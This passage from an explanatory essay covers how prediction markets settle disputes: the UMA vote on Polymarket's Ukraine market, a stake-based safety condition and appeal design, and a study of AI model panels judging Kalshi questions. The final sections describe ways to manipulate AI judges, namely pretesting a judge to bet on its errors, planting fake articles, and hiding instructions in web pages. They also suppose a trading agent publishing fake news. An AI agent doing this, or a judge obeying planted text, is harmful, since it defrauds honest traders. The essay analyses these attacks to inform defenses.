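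Polymarket acknowledged that the market had resolved too soon and that the result was unexpected. It denied that this was a "market failure," refused refunds and stood by UMA's voting process. UMA's foundation, Risk Labs, told the Journal in 2026 that it had never seen credible evidence of manipulation and that complaints came from a few traders who had lost money.

The system worked as designed in the sense that token holders voted and their vote settles disputes, but the same could be said of any result, however false. The same body of voters had already rejected the February agreement, and Polymarket itself thought the answer was wrong. Astral Codex Ten calls this the only case it knows of in which UMA truly broke down, rather than making a debatable decision.

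UMA's later reforms address only part of the problem. Approved proposers would probably not have proposed "yes" so early, but a "yes" holder could still have disputed a correct proposal and forced a vote. A higher threshold might have made no difference, because 99% of the votes were on one side.

The traders who pushed the price to 100% had predicted the ruling correctly. But anyone who read that price as a forecast of the deal would have thought the deal was certain.

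### What a vote needs to be safe

Liu and colleagues propose a condition for safe settlement: any group of voters able to force a wrong result must risk at least as much as it could gain. Let π be the most that a group could gain from a wrong ruling and α the share of the stake it needs to control the vote. The total stake W behind the vote must then satisfy

W ≥ π/α.

With UMA's 65% threshold, a market where a wrong ruling is worth $1 million needs about $1.54 million in stake. Attackers would have to control 65% of that, or $1 million, and would lose all of it if someone then slashed their stake. If attackers could have captured the entire $7 million in the Ukraine market, the vote would have needed about $10.8 million in stake.

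UMA doesn't meet this condition, because it takes only 0.1% of a stake, and only from voters on the losing side. Even if it also penalized attackers who won the vote, protecting $1 million at that rate would require $1.54 billion of stake. Confiscating whole stakes still wouldn't have been enough for 24 of the 3,029 disputed Polymarket markets that Liu and colleagues studied, because those markets needed more stake than all of UMA's voters had.

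Their proposed design keeps the proposals, disputes and vote, but adds a second level of judges:

1. For each disputed market, the system estimates the possible gain from a wrong ruling, for example from the value of the open positions.
2. It offers a reward for voting, and voters decide how much stake to put at risk on that market. The vote goes ahead only if they commit enough.
3. The market pays out after the vote, but the voters' stakes stay locked for a time, such as 48 hours.
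4. During that time, anyone can post a bond and appeal to a trusted authority. If the authority finds that the vote was wrong, it doesn't reverse the payout. It slashes the stakes behind the wrong result and uses the money to compensate the traders who lost.

Voters can use the same stake for several markets, so the system also has to check the total a voter could gain by corrupting them all. Suppose one voter with $1 million at stake is the only judge in two markets, and a wrong ruling in either is worth $600,000 to her. Corrupting one market isn't worthwhile, because she would risk at least $650,000. Corrupting both would bring in $1.2 million, and she could lose at most her $1 million stake.

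The rewards would cost little. Liu and colleagues simulated voters whose average cost of checking the evidence was $0.20, $1 or $4. In 99% of the markets with enough stake, the total reward needed was at most about $20, $120 or $480 respectively, which is less than a single $750 bond. The total is so low partly because one or a few large voters can often supply all the necessary stake. The vote may then reflect only one rich holder's opinion, which leaves traders heavily dependent on the appeal.

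The proof that manipulation doesn't pay rests on several assumptions:

- *Every wrong ruling leads to an appeal, and the authority always decides correctly.* If this happened only half the time, the required stake in the $1 million example would double to about $3.1 million.
- *The estimated gain is large enough.* An attacker may also hold bets on another exchange or have an outside interest in the ruling. Traders can also open new positions while the vote is under way. If the real gain were $3 million, the vote would need $4.6 million.
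- *Voters who check the evidence learn the right answer.* The model doesn't cover voters who skip the work and copy someone else.
- *There is a right answer.* Liu and colleagues exclude ambiguous markets, such as those on Zelensky's suit and Strategy's bitcoin, because nobody can fairly slash a voter for choosing one of two reasonable readings.

The design also requires an authority that everyone trusts. Kalshi's own staff already fill this role by settling every market, but outcomes can still be ambiguous. One Kalshi market on the size of the 2025 Oscars audience depended on the figure published by a major news source. The New York Times published one number shortly after the ceremony and a higher one the next day. Kalshi kept the first, which annoyed traders who had bet on the correct figure.

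### AI systems as judges

An AI model can read the rules and search the news for a few cents, so it is an obvious candidate to replace the first round of human judges. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* tested this on 1,189 Kalshi questions whose official outcomes were known. The judges were DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B and an OpenAI model, called GPT-5 Nano in the paper's text and GPT-4o in its tables. For each question, all three received the same evidence from up to ten web sources and had to answer "yes" or "no" and state their confidence.

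Each model was right 81% to 82% of the time, compared with 59% for always answering "no". Combining their answers in a vote weighted by confidence raised accuracy to 83.4%, far below the roughly 91% expected if the three models' errors were independent. Accuracy was about 93% on sports and finance, 79% on politics and only 58% on questions about companies.

In another version, the models read each other's reasoning before giving a final answer, and accuracy was only 76.1%. The study attributes the drop to confident models talking others out of correct answers, but something else in the setup, perhaps the prompts, probably explains most of it. The models changed their answers only 88 times, 45 for the worse and 43 for the better. That is a net loss of two answers out of 3,567, so they must have been about 76% accurate before the debate started.

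Agreement between models that hadn't seen each other's answers was a better guide to which rulings to trust:

| | High average confidence | Lower average confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three models agree | 97.9% correct (563 questions) | 75.4% correct (415 questions) |
| Two against one | 56.5% correct (46 questions) | 58.2% correct (165 questions) |

An exchange could let AI settle the 47% of questions in the first cell and send the rest to people. The AI would still get about 12 of its 563 rulings wrong.

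Many errors came from missing evidence. One question was whether the S&P 500 stock index would pass a certain level in 2025. The search returned only old forecasts, and all three models ruled "no" because forecasts don't prove that something happened. On another question, the sources implied that a budget bill would cut Medicaid by more than the $800 billion needed for a "yes". The bill had become law, but no source confirmed this, so all three models ruled "no".

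These models are old, and current ones would probably misread fewer documents. A better model still can't find a fact missing from its sources, but it could answer that there isn't enough information. The study didn't allow that answer, although "too early" is the most common ruling in UMA's votes. UMA's own AI tool can give that answer, for about half a cent per question.

That tool also compares its answers with the live price on Polymarket. This probably catches some mistakes, but it also lets traders influence the judge by buying contracts. Rahman and colleagues describe the same weakness in a simpler rule that settles a market once its price stays above 99 cents for long enough. A trader can hold the price there by trading with herself.

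### When traders and judges share a model

If a trading agent and the judge run on the same model, they will tend to misread a contract in the same way. The agent buys the wrong side, the judge rules in the agent's favor, and the trader who read the rules correctly loses her money. Losses then remove good traders from the market instead of bad ones. A developer who trains the next model on these rulings teaches it the same mistake.

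Using different models for the agent and the judge helps only somewhat, because models often make the same mistakes. In the study, Llama was also wrong on 77% of the questions that DeepSeek got wrong, and because each question had only two possible answers, both gave the same wrong one. If an agent built on DeepSeek traded after an event, when only the ruling was uncertain, and Llama were the judge, Llama's rulings would reward about three-quarters of the agent's misreadings. The figure would be somewhat lower with the OpenAI model as the judge.

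A trader who knows which model will judge a contract can also test its ruling in advance by giving it the contract's rules and the latest news. Suppose the right answer is clearly "yes," so "no" contracts cost 5 cents, but the model consistently rules "no." She could buy 10,000 "no" contracts at an average of 10 cents and turn $1,000 into $10,000. An agent could run this test on every open market each hour. A judge that is right 98% of the time may therefore be much less reliable in the markets where the most money is at stake, because traders will bet on the 2% it gets wrong.

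Sending split decisions to people doesn't catch these cases, since the models give the same answer. An exchange could instead keep the choice of model secret or pick one at random, but because models make correlated errors, traders could still predict the decision fairly well with their own model. Letting anyone appeal to a person is safer, because the traders who read the rules correctly have a reason to pay for the appeal.

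A vote of token holders can go wrong in the same way as the earlier example of auditors who asked the same chatbot. In their cheapest simulated case, which costs $0.20 per check, Liu and colleagues assume that voters use AI to examine the evidence.

### Evidence written for the judge

A trader can also change the evidence the judge relies on, as humans have already done. One Polymarket contract asked whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad, and its rules relied on maps from the Institute for the Study of War, a research group. According to Astral Codex Ten, the institute's map falsely showed the town as captured a few hours before the deadline. Polymarket settled the market as "yes," and the Russian advance then disappeared from the map. The institute said the change was unapproved and fired a staff member.

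An AI judge that searches the whole web is easier to manipulate, because a trader doesn't need access to a trusted source. A human trader or an AI agent could write and publish a plausible news story, or a page with hidden instructions that the judge may mistake for its operator's. Suppose a trader holds 10,000 contracts that should lose but would pay $1 each if the judge ruled wrongly. If spending $100 on fake articles raises the chance of a wrong ruling from 2% to 10%, her expected payout rises by $800.

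The safety condition for votes doesn't protect against a planted article, because it relies on voters risking their stakes. Someone who plants an article doesn't vote and has no stake to lose. Honest voters or models misled by the article could have their stakes slashed instead.

Nobody seems to have measured how well panels of AI judges resist such attacks. The Kalshi study leaves the question to future work and notes that its three models would all have read the same planted source. If the source fooled only two models, the split would send the question to a person, but if it fooled all three, they might be unanimous and confident.

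Exchanges can make planting evidence harder by naming the acceptable sources before trading starts, so that a new website doesn't count as evidence. The Myrnohrad market did name its source, but a delay between the deadline and the ruling would have helped there, since the false map soon disappeared. Delays tie up traders' money, though, and don't help if nobody corrects the false report.
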